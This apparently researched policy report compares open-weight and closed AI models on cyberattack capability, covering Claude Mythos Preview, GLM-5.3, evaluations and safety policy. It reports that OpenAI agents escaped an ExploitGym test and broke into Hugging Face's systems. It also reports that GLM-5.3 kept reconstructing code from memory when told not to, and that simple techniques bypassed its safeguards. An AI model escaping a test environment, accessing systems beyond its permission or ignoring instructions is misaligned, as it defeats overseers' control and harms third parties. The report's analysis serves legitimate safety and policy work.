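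Closed developers also have stronger models than the public can use, and Epoch's index leaves out any model without enough public results. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. A lag counted from release dates leaves out those months. Defenders outside the company gain nothing from a model that only its developer can use, but they can prepare if the developer gives them early access. Anthropic gave defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, about four months before Z.AI released GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits by itself.

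For general ability, both of the larger biases make the lag look too short, so CAISI's estimate of six to eight months is probably more accurate than Raschka's two or three. The estimates for hacking are harder to correct because an attacker has good reason to put effort into a downloaded model, which could make up for some of its weakness on unfamiliar tasks.

### Is the lag shrinking?

AISI's figures for the lag in hacking fell between 2025 and 2026, while Epoch's general average rose slightly. Raschka's figures for the lag at each model's release show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights were released on 1 December 2026.

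Cloutier and colleagues, at the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue that the time open-weight models take to match closed ones halves with each era of AI development. They divide the period since 2022 into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, with different benchmarks for each. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, o1-preview, and 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues treat as the first model of the agent era. But GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on their agent benchmarks, and open-weight models took six months to match it. With only three eras to compare, the choice of starting model makes a large difference to the trend.

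Their explanation of the pattern is more convincing than the halving. A closed developer makes a research advance and pulls ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. The lag would then grow after each new kind of advance and shrink as the method spread. This is a reason not to extrapolate AISI's downward trend. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

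### Learning from closed models' answers

Distillation from closed models is one way to catch up quickly, but the evidence that particular open-weight models caught up this way consists largely of accusations. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at Graphistry, who had tested GLM-5.2 on security work, suggested the model might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.AI did not respond to Axios. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 less than eight weeks before GLM-5.2 came out, so any distillation from it would have been fast.

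People also disagree about how good a distilled model can be. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 said that unauthorised copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but can appear comparable on selected benchmarks. A day later, Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer consistently true, citing GLM-5.1's hacking ability as a counterexample. After distilling a model, a developer can improve the copy with its own training, so the copy may match or surpass its source in some subjects.

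If open-weight developers catch up mainly through distillation, the lag can shrink to the time it takes to collect a closed model's answers and train on them, but they still have to wait for access to that model. Restricting access would then keep training material from imitators as well as the capability from attackers. If open-weight developers progress mainly through their own research, a restriction does not slow them. GLM-5.3 followed Mythos Preview quickly even though few outsiders could use Mythos Preview, which suggests that Z.AI did not need to copy it directly. Z.AI could still have learned from other closed models that were on sale.

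### Computing power

Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese and have far less computing power than their American competitors. About 72% of the world's AI computing capacity added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. In Epoch AI's comparison by country, which starts in 2023, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average and never by less than four.

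Matching an existing model seems to take much less computing than being first to reach its level. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as many, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on Epoch's index, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5, a difference well within the uncertainty.

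A shortage of chips may therefore keep Chinese developers from taking the lead without making the lag much longer. The shortage would matter more if the next advances depended on very large training runs that nobody could imitate with much less computing power. Ample computing power does not guarantee a short lag, since Amazon was further behind with Ergo than Moonshot was with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The lag in months can also stay the same while the gap in ability grows, if closed models improve faster. Defenders would then have no more time than before, but attackers using open-weight models would be further behind the tools available to defenders. Mantell and Stewart reported that the best closed models scored 171 on Epoch's cyber index in October 2026, 11 points above GLM-5.3.

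### Biology

None of these estimates shows how long a restriction on biological capabilities would last. AISI says its results cover only hacking and cannot be used to infer anything about other capabilities. CAISI's published biology test for GLM-5.2 did not check accuracy, and the science questions in the general indexes do not measure practical help in a laboratory.

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss provides a rough comparison from 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, released in July, scored higher than OpenAI's o3 from April on long written questions about biological threats, a lag of about three months. None of the open-weight models had caught up with o3 on troubleshooting laboratory procedures. A closed developer would have estimated how much time it had very differently depending on which kind of test it used.

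## Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3: a restricted capability becomes downloadable

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general sale because it considered the model too good at attacking software. It gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing so they could repair important software before attackers had a similar tool. Less than five months later, the Chinese company Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model with much of the same skill. The dates of the two releases show how long the restriction lasted, but not what defenders gained from it.

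### Why Anthropic restricted the model

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) called the model "strikingly capable" at computer security. Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* attributes its hacking skill to training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work.

One of Anthropic's primary reasons for restricting Mythos Preview was its ability to build complete attacks, or exploits, from flaws. This worried Anthropic more than its ability to find them. One flaw often gives an attacker only a small advantage, such as a way to read off-limits memory, and a serious attack may have to combine several. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview could both turn flaws into these building blocks and assemble them into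 a complete exploit.

A Chinese summary of that post, jixiaxue 知识库's *衡量大语言模型开发漏洞利用的能力* (2026), reports that Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, the test built on Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the best other model did so on two. On ExploitGym, which covers 898 flaws in many programs, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw 157 times within two hours, compared with 15 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February.

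AISI's tests supported Anthropic's account. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network that AISI later used to test Kimi K3. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

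Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a second simulation that includes industrial control systems. It got stuck on the ordinary computers, so the failure is only weak evidence of how well it handles industrial equipment. Its performance on the simulations was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to improve further with more tokens. A month later AISI tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

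Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating. In a June review, Epoch AI relayed their argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 in April too, so if they were right, the public could use a model with similar hacking skills within weeks of Anthropic restricting Mythos Preview. But people still had to use GPT-5.5 through OpenAI, which could monitor them and cut off their access.

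### What the defenders found

Project Glasswing's members included Apple, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic also gave more than 40 other organisations access to Mythos Preview, supplied $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. Members were to find and patch flaws in code they controlled before Mythos Preview or a similar model became widely available.

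They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, as Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic later reported. That figure counts discoveries, and a flaw stays dangerous until somebody writes a fix and the people running the software install it. Installing a fix can take much longer than writing it. In *a year to fix security*, the programmer jyn thought that AI could now find and repair flaws faster than people could, and that "deploying the fixes" was the remaining hard part.

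In May, Anthropic forecast that Mythos-level models would be widely available within six to twelve months, according to jixiaxue 知识库.

### Z.AI announces GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and warned that it was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously cited safety publicly as a reason to delay an open release (quoted in eWeek, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, 2026). Wagner is not fully independent, since Concordia AI later wrote a risk framework with Z.AI, but the delay was a real change from how DeepSeek had released R1.

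The table gives scores from *GLM-5.3*, Z.AI's model card, alongside those for Mythos 5, which succeeded Mythos Preview in June. Baptista and Chen of Reuters explain that Mythos 5 is a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, and that only vetted organisations can use it. CyberGym tests whether a model can find and confirm known flaws, and the other two tests cover building attacks.

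| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, two-hour limit | 29 tasks | 105 tasks | 181 tasks |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | 39 tasks | 130 tasks | 247 tasks |

GLM-5.3 had caught up with the best closed models at finding flaws, then, but not at exploiting them.

For the ExploitGym time limits, Z.AI converted each model's running time using a published speed, 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3, instead of using hours on a clock. The different speeds suggest that the models had unequal token budgets, although noze's *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by an Italian technology company, takes the conversion to mean that the budgets were equal. If the two-hour limit means two hours at each model's usual speed, GLM-5.3 could write almost three times as much as K3, which would explain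 some of its lead on this test (105 tasks to 36).

### Was the skill a surprise?

Z.AI wrote that the hacking ability had developed "faster than we expected" as the company scaled up the last stage of training. But Axios reported that Z.AI had specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article, suggests that Z.AI intended the improvement in finding flaws but not the much larger one in exploiting them, and the scores fit that account. Training a model to help defenders may therefore also make it more useful to attackers.

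GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from further training. Within two months of publishing GLM-5.2, Z.AI had more than doubled that model's score on ExploitBench. Few attackers could copy Z.AI's training, though a rival company or a government might. The result also limits what one can conclude from OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, in which extra training on hacking challenges barely helped. Z.AI used far more varied practice tasks, many of them built by agents.

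### What happened during the delay

Z.AI, whose Chinese name is Zhipu, had worked with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with security companies including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Their trials found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them in Android, Windows and macOS. *Chinese AI Giant* rates more than 1,000 of these as medium to high risk, whereas Axios rates more than 1,000 as high or critical and attributes the findings to Z.AI's GLM models generally, not GLM-5.3 alone.

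These trials are good evidence that the model can find flaws in real software, but they don't test whether a criminal could misuse it. To prevent misuse, Z.AI relied on a "trusted access" programme and on new safeguards meant to reject malicious requests while still helping with legitimate security work. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reported that the most sensitive functions would at first go only to selected partners and verified users. Z.AI could enforce such limits while it held the only copy, but it acknowledged that after the release it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model.

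The delay lasted about eleven days instead of two weeks. When noze checked Hugging Face on 2 September, it dated the weights to 25 August. Some accounts give 28 August, two weeks after the announcement, but the earlier date is better supported. The files may have appeared slightly after 25 August, because a developer can create a Hugging Face page before opening it to the public.

Nothing Z.AI published suggests that a test result could have stopped the release. Z.AI announced the length of the delay before the tests were finished and named no score or finding that would have led it to withhold the weights. It released the weights with a licence and detailed notes on how it had run its benchmarks, but included no results on how well the new safeguards worked and no test of a copy retrained for harm. The partners may have found problems that Z.AI fixed privately, but Z.AI had made no public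 promise to wait if they found one it could not fix.

The GLM-5.3 licence requires any business that sells access to models and has revenue above $10 billion a year to pass a security review by Z.AI before any commercial use of the model. Everyone else may use, change and sell it freely. The review is something like a gate and might make a large cloud provider more careful, but a criminal would ignore it. GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 321 billion parameters, has the ordinary MIT licence, which requires no review.

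By 2 September, Hugging Face had counted 94,403 downloads of the full model and 441,348 of Flash. Other people had already uploaded compressed copies that needed less hardware.

### The argument over releasing it

On 17 August, before the weights were released, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to Z.AI's announcement and warned that open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.AI and benefits if people distrust free models. The warning was also awkward for OpenAI because a few weeks earlier its own agents had escaped from an ExploitGym test and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

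Z.AI argued that defenders need these tools as much as attackers do. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," it wrote, calling for an "open shield." *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), first published in Wired, reports that Z.AI launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code for vulnerabilities, alongside the model. Z.AI also offered to scan the code of open-source projects.

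The price difference strongly supports this argument. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once the credits ran out. Z.AI charges $1.40 and $4.40 for GLM-5.3, about 18 and 28 times less. A small company that Anthropic would never have invited into Glasswing could afford to use GLM-5.3 to search its own code for vulnerabilities. Refusals also support the argument. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, American models declined to help, so it used GLM-5.2.

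But most of this does not require publishing the weights. Z.AI could have kept them private and offered cheap scanning through OpenVuln and its API, with checks on users. Having the weights also gives defenders privacy and independence from the supplier, but attackers want these too.

### What testers found once the weights were out

Four organisations tested GLM-5.3 in the two months after its release. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports results from three of them. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026), covers the fourth in detail.

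| Tester | Published | Design | Result for GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 17 September | ExploitBench, best of three tries at each of 41 flaws | About 9.8 points out of 16 |
| Anthropic | 29 September | Attempts to build working attacks | 12% succeeded |
| Anthropic | 29 September | Simple techniques for getting past the safeguards | 64% to 100% succeeded |
| Irregular, a security research company | Late October | 13 simulated attacks with several stages | 3 completed at least once |
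| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 30 October | ExploitBench, one try at each flaw | 8.34 points out of 16 |

CAISI's score for GLM-5.3 was higher than Z.AI's own ExploitBench score of 54.4%, which is equivalent to 8.7 points, so Z.AI had not inflated its results. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model and put it about four months behind the leading American systems.

The Japanese institute nearly reached the opposite conclusion. At the start of October it had reported, based on tests of GLM-5.2, that the ability to build advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It then ran the same tests on GLM-5.3, which averaged 0.61 points, well below the older model's 2.80. The score was low because ExploitBench gives credit only when a model submits its code to a grading tool, and the logs showed that GLM-5.3 had never called the tool on 32 of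 the 41 flaws.

The institute changed three settings that controlled how the software around the model handled its reasoning, including whether the model received its earlier reasoning at each new step. GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34 and GLM-5.2's to 3.37. GLM-5.3 now reached the most serious level on eight flaws, seven of them with full code execution. Claude Opus 4.8 had reached that level on one flaw and GLM-5.2 on none. The institute changed all three settings together, so it does not know which of them raised the scores.

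An evaluation gate based on the first run would have passed GLM-5.3 as harmless, even though the weights were the same in both runs and nobody was trying to hide anything. The testers had reason to doubt the low result because Z.AI and CAISI had already published much higher scores, but a developer testing a new model before release has no such scores for comparison.

ExploitBench runs the JavaScript engine by itself, without the other protections in a real browser, so taking control of the engine does not mean taking over somebody's computer. The flaws are also public, so GLM-5.3's training data may include analyses of them or even working exploits. The Japanese institute adds that a poor result in one set-up does not prove that a model lacks an ability, since people who download the weights can change the tools and try again.

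Trying again is fairly cheap. Running the model on all 41 flaws would have cost about $679 at Z.AI's prices, or $97 for each flaw on which it achieved full code execution.

### Longer attacks, and a problem with memory

Irregular's test was closer to a real intrusion. Its 13 scenarios were drawn from real incidents and required the model to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on each other and recover when something failed. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of them, starting from a foothold in one application, reaching internal services and coordinating work across several machines. Irregular had not seen an open-weight model do as well before. In a separate assessment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios, but the two sets of scenarios were not identical.

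Irregular also planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed code from memory, which sometimes gave it an early clue and sometimes confirmed what it had already found. It repeatedly did this even when told not to. Such recall could make a model look better at finding flaws than it is, because a model that remembers the original program can notice what the testers changed. In real software, the flaw is usually in the original, so remembering that version would not reveal it. Closed models also recall code in such tests, so the recall is a reason to doubt the test more than GLM-5.3 in particular.

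### How much the safeguards mattered

Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in at least 64% of their simulated tests, and in some tests every time. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased malicious users' ability to hack, but accepted that it could also help defenders.

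Anthropic sells a competitor to GLM-5.3, and its conclusion supports the case for keeping models closed. jyn pointed out this financial motive but believed the findings anyway. Irregular's report that GLM-5.3 refused none of its offensive tasks independently supports them. Anthropic also had something to lose by reporting that a free model built working attacks almost as often as Mythos did (12% of the time versus 14%).

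Anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards, so the bypass rate is most useful for judging what Z.AI's delay accomplished. The company had said it needed the time to strengthen its safeguards, and a month later a competitor bypassed them with simple methods.

### How long the head start lasted

Defenders outside Anthropic first got Mythos Preview on 7 April, 140 days before the release of GLM-5.3's weights on 25 August. They could not use Mythos 5 for part of June because a US government order took it offline for about two weeks.

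The count assumes that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview, which is true only on some tests. In Anthropic's comparison, it fell short of Mythos Preview by about a seventh. Two other comparisons are rougher because they combine results from different testers. On ExploitGym with the two-hour limit, GLM-5.3 solved 105 of 869 tasks and Mythos Preview solved 157 of 898, so GLM-5.3's success rate was about 30% lower. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 flaws, while GLM-5.3 did so on seven in the Japanese test. The head start had not ended for the hardest exploits by 25 August, and Anthropic's forecast of six to twelve months may still prove about right.

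Defenders' head start may have ended sooner for finding flaws. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that GLM-5.2, which Z.AI published on 16 June, 70 days after Anthropic's announcement, had matched Mythos at this task. Z.AI's own figures put GLM-5.2 almost seven points behind Mythos 5 on CyberGym, so "matched" overstates the result. Still, a defender planning around 20 weeks had perhaps half that time before attackers could search for flaws privately with a model nearly as good.

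### Useful months, or a delay of the inevitable?

Lawfare called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. It argued that governments should worry less about guardrails and export bans and more about securing their own systems and those of companies.

The forecast is plausible, but Anthropic had made much the same one. It restricted Mythos Preview because it expected other models to catch up, and it never presented the restriction as permanent. Glasswing was also an attempt to do what Lawfare recommends. It let members look for flaws with a tool that attackers did not have. Without the restriction, attackers could have started looking on the same day. Members made more than 10,000 discoveries in 20 weeks, which suggests that the head start was useful.

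A better objection is that only a small group got the time. The companies in Glasswing maintain software that billions of people use, but their repairs protect only those whose systems are updated. A hospital running an old system gained nothing from a fix Microsoft released in June if it had not installed it by August. AISI's advice in April was mostly about basics: security updates, access controls, careful configuration and logging. Organisations could do all of this without Mythos Preview, and a longer restriction would not have made them do it.

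Restricting the best model also does little to stop attackers who don't need it. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe worries about ordinary criminal groups, most of which are not held up by any single task such as writing exploits. A private model that is fairly good at many tasks could let one person direct several hacking agents through a whole break-in. If Saxe is right, such groups got most of what they wanted when Z.AI published GLM-5.2 in June, and neither Anthropic's restriction nor Z.AI's delay in August affected them much. The 20 weeks mattered more for attacks that need difficult new exploits against well-defended software. Anthropic was most worried about those attacks, and GLM-5.3 is still furthest behind in them.

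## Safety policies and laws when a capability can already be downloaded

After Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights, no developer or government could withdraw the model's hacking ability from public use. Rules can still affect what other companies do with their own models, whether the next developer publishes its weights, and which organisations may use a model that is already public. The table lists the main rules and proposals as of December 2026.

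| Instrument | Whom it binds | When it applies | Does it reach foreign developers? | Does it reach existing copies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed developers' own policies | The company that wrote the policy | Before and during its own deployments | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market | Before release and afterwards | Yes, though enforcement may be difficult | Only if someone alters a copy substantially |
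| Concordia AI and Z.AI framework | Nobody; developers may adopt it | From before training until after release | Any developer can adopt it | No |
| US order of June 2026 | Anthropic | After release | No | Anthropic held all the copies |
| House chairs' proposals of November 2026 | Federal contractors and operators of sensitive infrastructure | When they choose or run a model | Only through lost customers | Yes, if one of these organisations runs the copy |
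| Chinese registration rules | Companies offering AI products to the Chinese public | Before a product launches | Only if they serve that public | No |

### How closed developers respond to a less careful rival

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases, without comparable safeguards, a model with High or Critical capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. It added this clause to the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support that claim.

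OpenAI can meet these conditions more easily when the competitor has published its weights, because almost any safeguard on OpenAI's service would be more protective than those on a private copy. It could also more easily argue that relaxing its rules adds little risk, because attackers can already download the capability.

That argument can go wrong because each threshold covers a wide range of ability. Two models can both count as High in cybersecurity even though one is much better at building attacks, as Anthropic's Mythos 5 is compared with GLM-5.3. If a company relaxed its safeguards on a model as strong as Mythos 5 because GLM-5.3 was free to download, it would give attackers capabilities they couldn't get from GLM-5.3. The condition about overall risk is therefore the most important one, and OpenAI itself decides whether that condition is met. Toh and Jain note that developers who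 classify their own models can act quickly, but without independent verification.

Competitors' releases can also influence OpenAI's decisions when it doesn't invoke the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when judging whether the safeguards on a High-capability model are sufficient. OpenAI has not promised to disclose how much this baseline affects a particular decision.

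OpenAI's framework rates a model High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, capable models published by Z.AI or Moonshot cannot lower the rating of OpenAI's next model. They can only change the safeguards that OpenAI requires for it.

Anthropic has no equivalent clause for lowering its existing safeguards, but it has changed what it promises to do in future. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that on 24 February 2026 the company replaced the policy in which it had promised to pause if protections were not ready. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

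The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plans include keeping its current protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone.

An appendix to the July 2026 version sets out when competitors' behaviour would require Anthropic to delay. It applies to "highly capable" models, a category based on whether AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or has dramatically accelerated AI progress.

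- If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

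The appendix leaves out the situation that open-weight models are most likely to create, in which another developer publishes the weights of a highly capable model with weak safeguards. Anthropic would no longer be clearly ahead, so the first commitment would lapse. The second would not apply because one competitor would lack strong safety measures. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but it has not promised to pause.

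These commitments may soon matter in practice. In November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated AI progress, based on what it expected from future models.

Google DeepMind took a similar position in February 2025, in the second version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It presented its protections as recommendations for the industry and warned that its own adoption might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested in early 2026 that, without regulation, no company could slow development alone.

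### Has anyone used these clauses, and should they exist?

OpenAI would have to announce publicly that it was using its clause, and it does not appear to have done so. Instead, on 1 September 2026, a week after Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, which calls for stronger safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The clause may change, because OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

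Anthropic rewrote its policy before the problem it feared had occurred. In July it still described the situation as one that "has not yet arisen", so no particular open-weight release had forced the change.

Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism soon after it appeared. The main objection to such clauses is that they can produce the result Anthropic wants to avoid, because if each company lowers its safeguards when a competitor does, the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone.

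Which side is right depends on what one company's restraint can still achieve. While only Anthropic had a model like Mythos Preview, restricting access to it gave defenders months to look for flaws. Once a similar model is free to download, restricting the closed one mostly deters people who won't bother to find and run an alternative. It also hinders defenders, as Hugging Face found when American models refused to help it investigate a break-in.

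A company could reasonably respond to such a release by refusing fewer requests from verified defenders. The case for giving up monitoring or account bans is weaker, because they have little effect on most legitimate users and can still catch an attacker who prefers the better closed model. OpenAI's clause allows either kind of change, so the clause's value depends on how narrowly the company uses it.

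None of these clauses can excuse a company from the law. Anthropic uses separate documents to address legal requirements that differ from its policy. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses duties under the EU AI Act, covers harmful manipulation of people, including election interference.

### What the EU requires of open models

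The EU AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Its recitals list direct download as one way to place a model on the market, so a Chinese developer cannot avoid the Act just by publishing weights instead of selling a service.

The Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. According to Tse and colleagues, providers of open models with systemic risk must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattack.

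The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Toh and Jain warn that compute becomes a less reliable guide to capability as training methods improve. Kimi K2.5 roughly matched GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index, but by Epoch's estimate its training took a little over half the threshold amount. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users, but people may have downloaded the weights before the Commission notices the model and acts.

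A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. The Code works much like an evaluation gate for developers who sign its safety chapter, because they agree to put a model on the market only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the first signatories. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the first list. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show it in some other way.

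Under the Code, signatories also don't have to apply its security measures against theft to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are public. This makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one anyone can download. The exemption doesn't cover the Code's other safety commitments, so it is narrower than OpenAI's clause. Still, each stronger open-weight release reduces the number of closed models that signatories have to protect against theft.

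After release, the provider of an open-weight model must still report serious incidents, but it cannot see how people use their copies, so it has to learn of incidents from victims, researchers and hosting companies. It can warn users, publish a corrected version, and take down its official download page. The Act lets the Commission order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For an open-weight model, such an order would stop only new downloads from the provider's own pages.

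Someone who modifies a model can become a provider too. According to Tse and colleagues, this depends on whether the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines suggest a simpler indicator, whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Refusal ablation uses almost no computing power, so a person who uploads an uncensored copy would fall far below that threshold, even though the change may matter more for misuse than months of further training on ordinary text.

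### A framework written for open-weight developers

The EU's rules cover open and closed models together. Tse and colleagues wrote their November 2026 framework specifically for near-frontier open-weight models. The framework is voluntary and does not commit Z.AI, which helped write it, to following its recommendations.

To set the lower thresholds that the framework recommends for open weights, developers should consider four factors together:

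- the deployment environment, meaning where and under what oversight people will run the model;
- the threat source, meaning who could misuse it and what resources they have;
- the enabling capability, meaning the most a well-resourced person could get out of the weights by retraining them;
- societal resilience, meaning how well society can withstand and recover from the harm.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what the fourth can offset. Publishing weights makes the environment less controlled and adds possible attackers, so the threshold has to be lower.

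Tse and colleagues ask for a "holistic judgment" and don't say how much lower, so two developers could follow the framework carefully and reach opposite decisions about the same model. The fourth factor is also difficult to apply to a model that anyone in the world can download. The same release exposes both a bank that installs security updates the same day and a hospital with old systems, though the bank can absorb more risk.

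Tse and colleagues want worst-case tests before release to include malicious fine-tuning, weight editing, model merging and the insertion of hidden triggers. They also want auditors to have full access to the weights and internal activity. If the developer changes the training data, the model's tools or the form of release, it should repeat the affected tests. A company that decides to publish the weights of a model it has offered through an API therefore could not rely on its earlier results.

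The developer then places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Level of risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for uncensored or maliciously retrained copies | Publish the weights with documentation, and follow reports of their effects |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with protections from the developer and hosting platforms | Release in stages, restrict access to vetted users, or host the model while evaluating a release of the weights |
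| Red | The model crosses a red line, for example in cyberattack or biological threats | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate again |

The yellow zone is the hardest to adapt to open weights. Under the older framework on which this one is based, developers of closed models manage yellow-zone risks through identity checks, filters on requests and answers, and oversight of where customers deploy the model. A developer loses all three when it publishes the weights. In practice, a yellow rating means the developer should keep control of the model for now and publish freely only if new evidence moves it into the green zone.

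Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3's staged release as an example of choosing an appropriate release method, and report that Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. They don't place the model in a zone. A green rating would require evidence that altered copies were acceptably safe, and Z.AI published none with the weights.

The framework also bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. Models that surpass them need the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, models that match them need standardised tests, and models well behind them need only simplified tests. This saves effort on weak models, but it could also mean lighter testing of dangerous ones. If closed models improve quickly, an open-weight model could be well behind them and still be able to build working attacks. The red lines are meant to stop a dangerous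 release however the model compares, but a simplified evaluation might not reveal that the model had crossed one.

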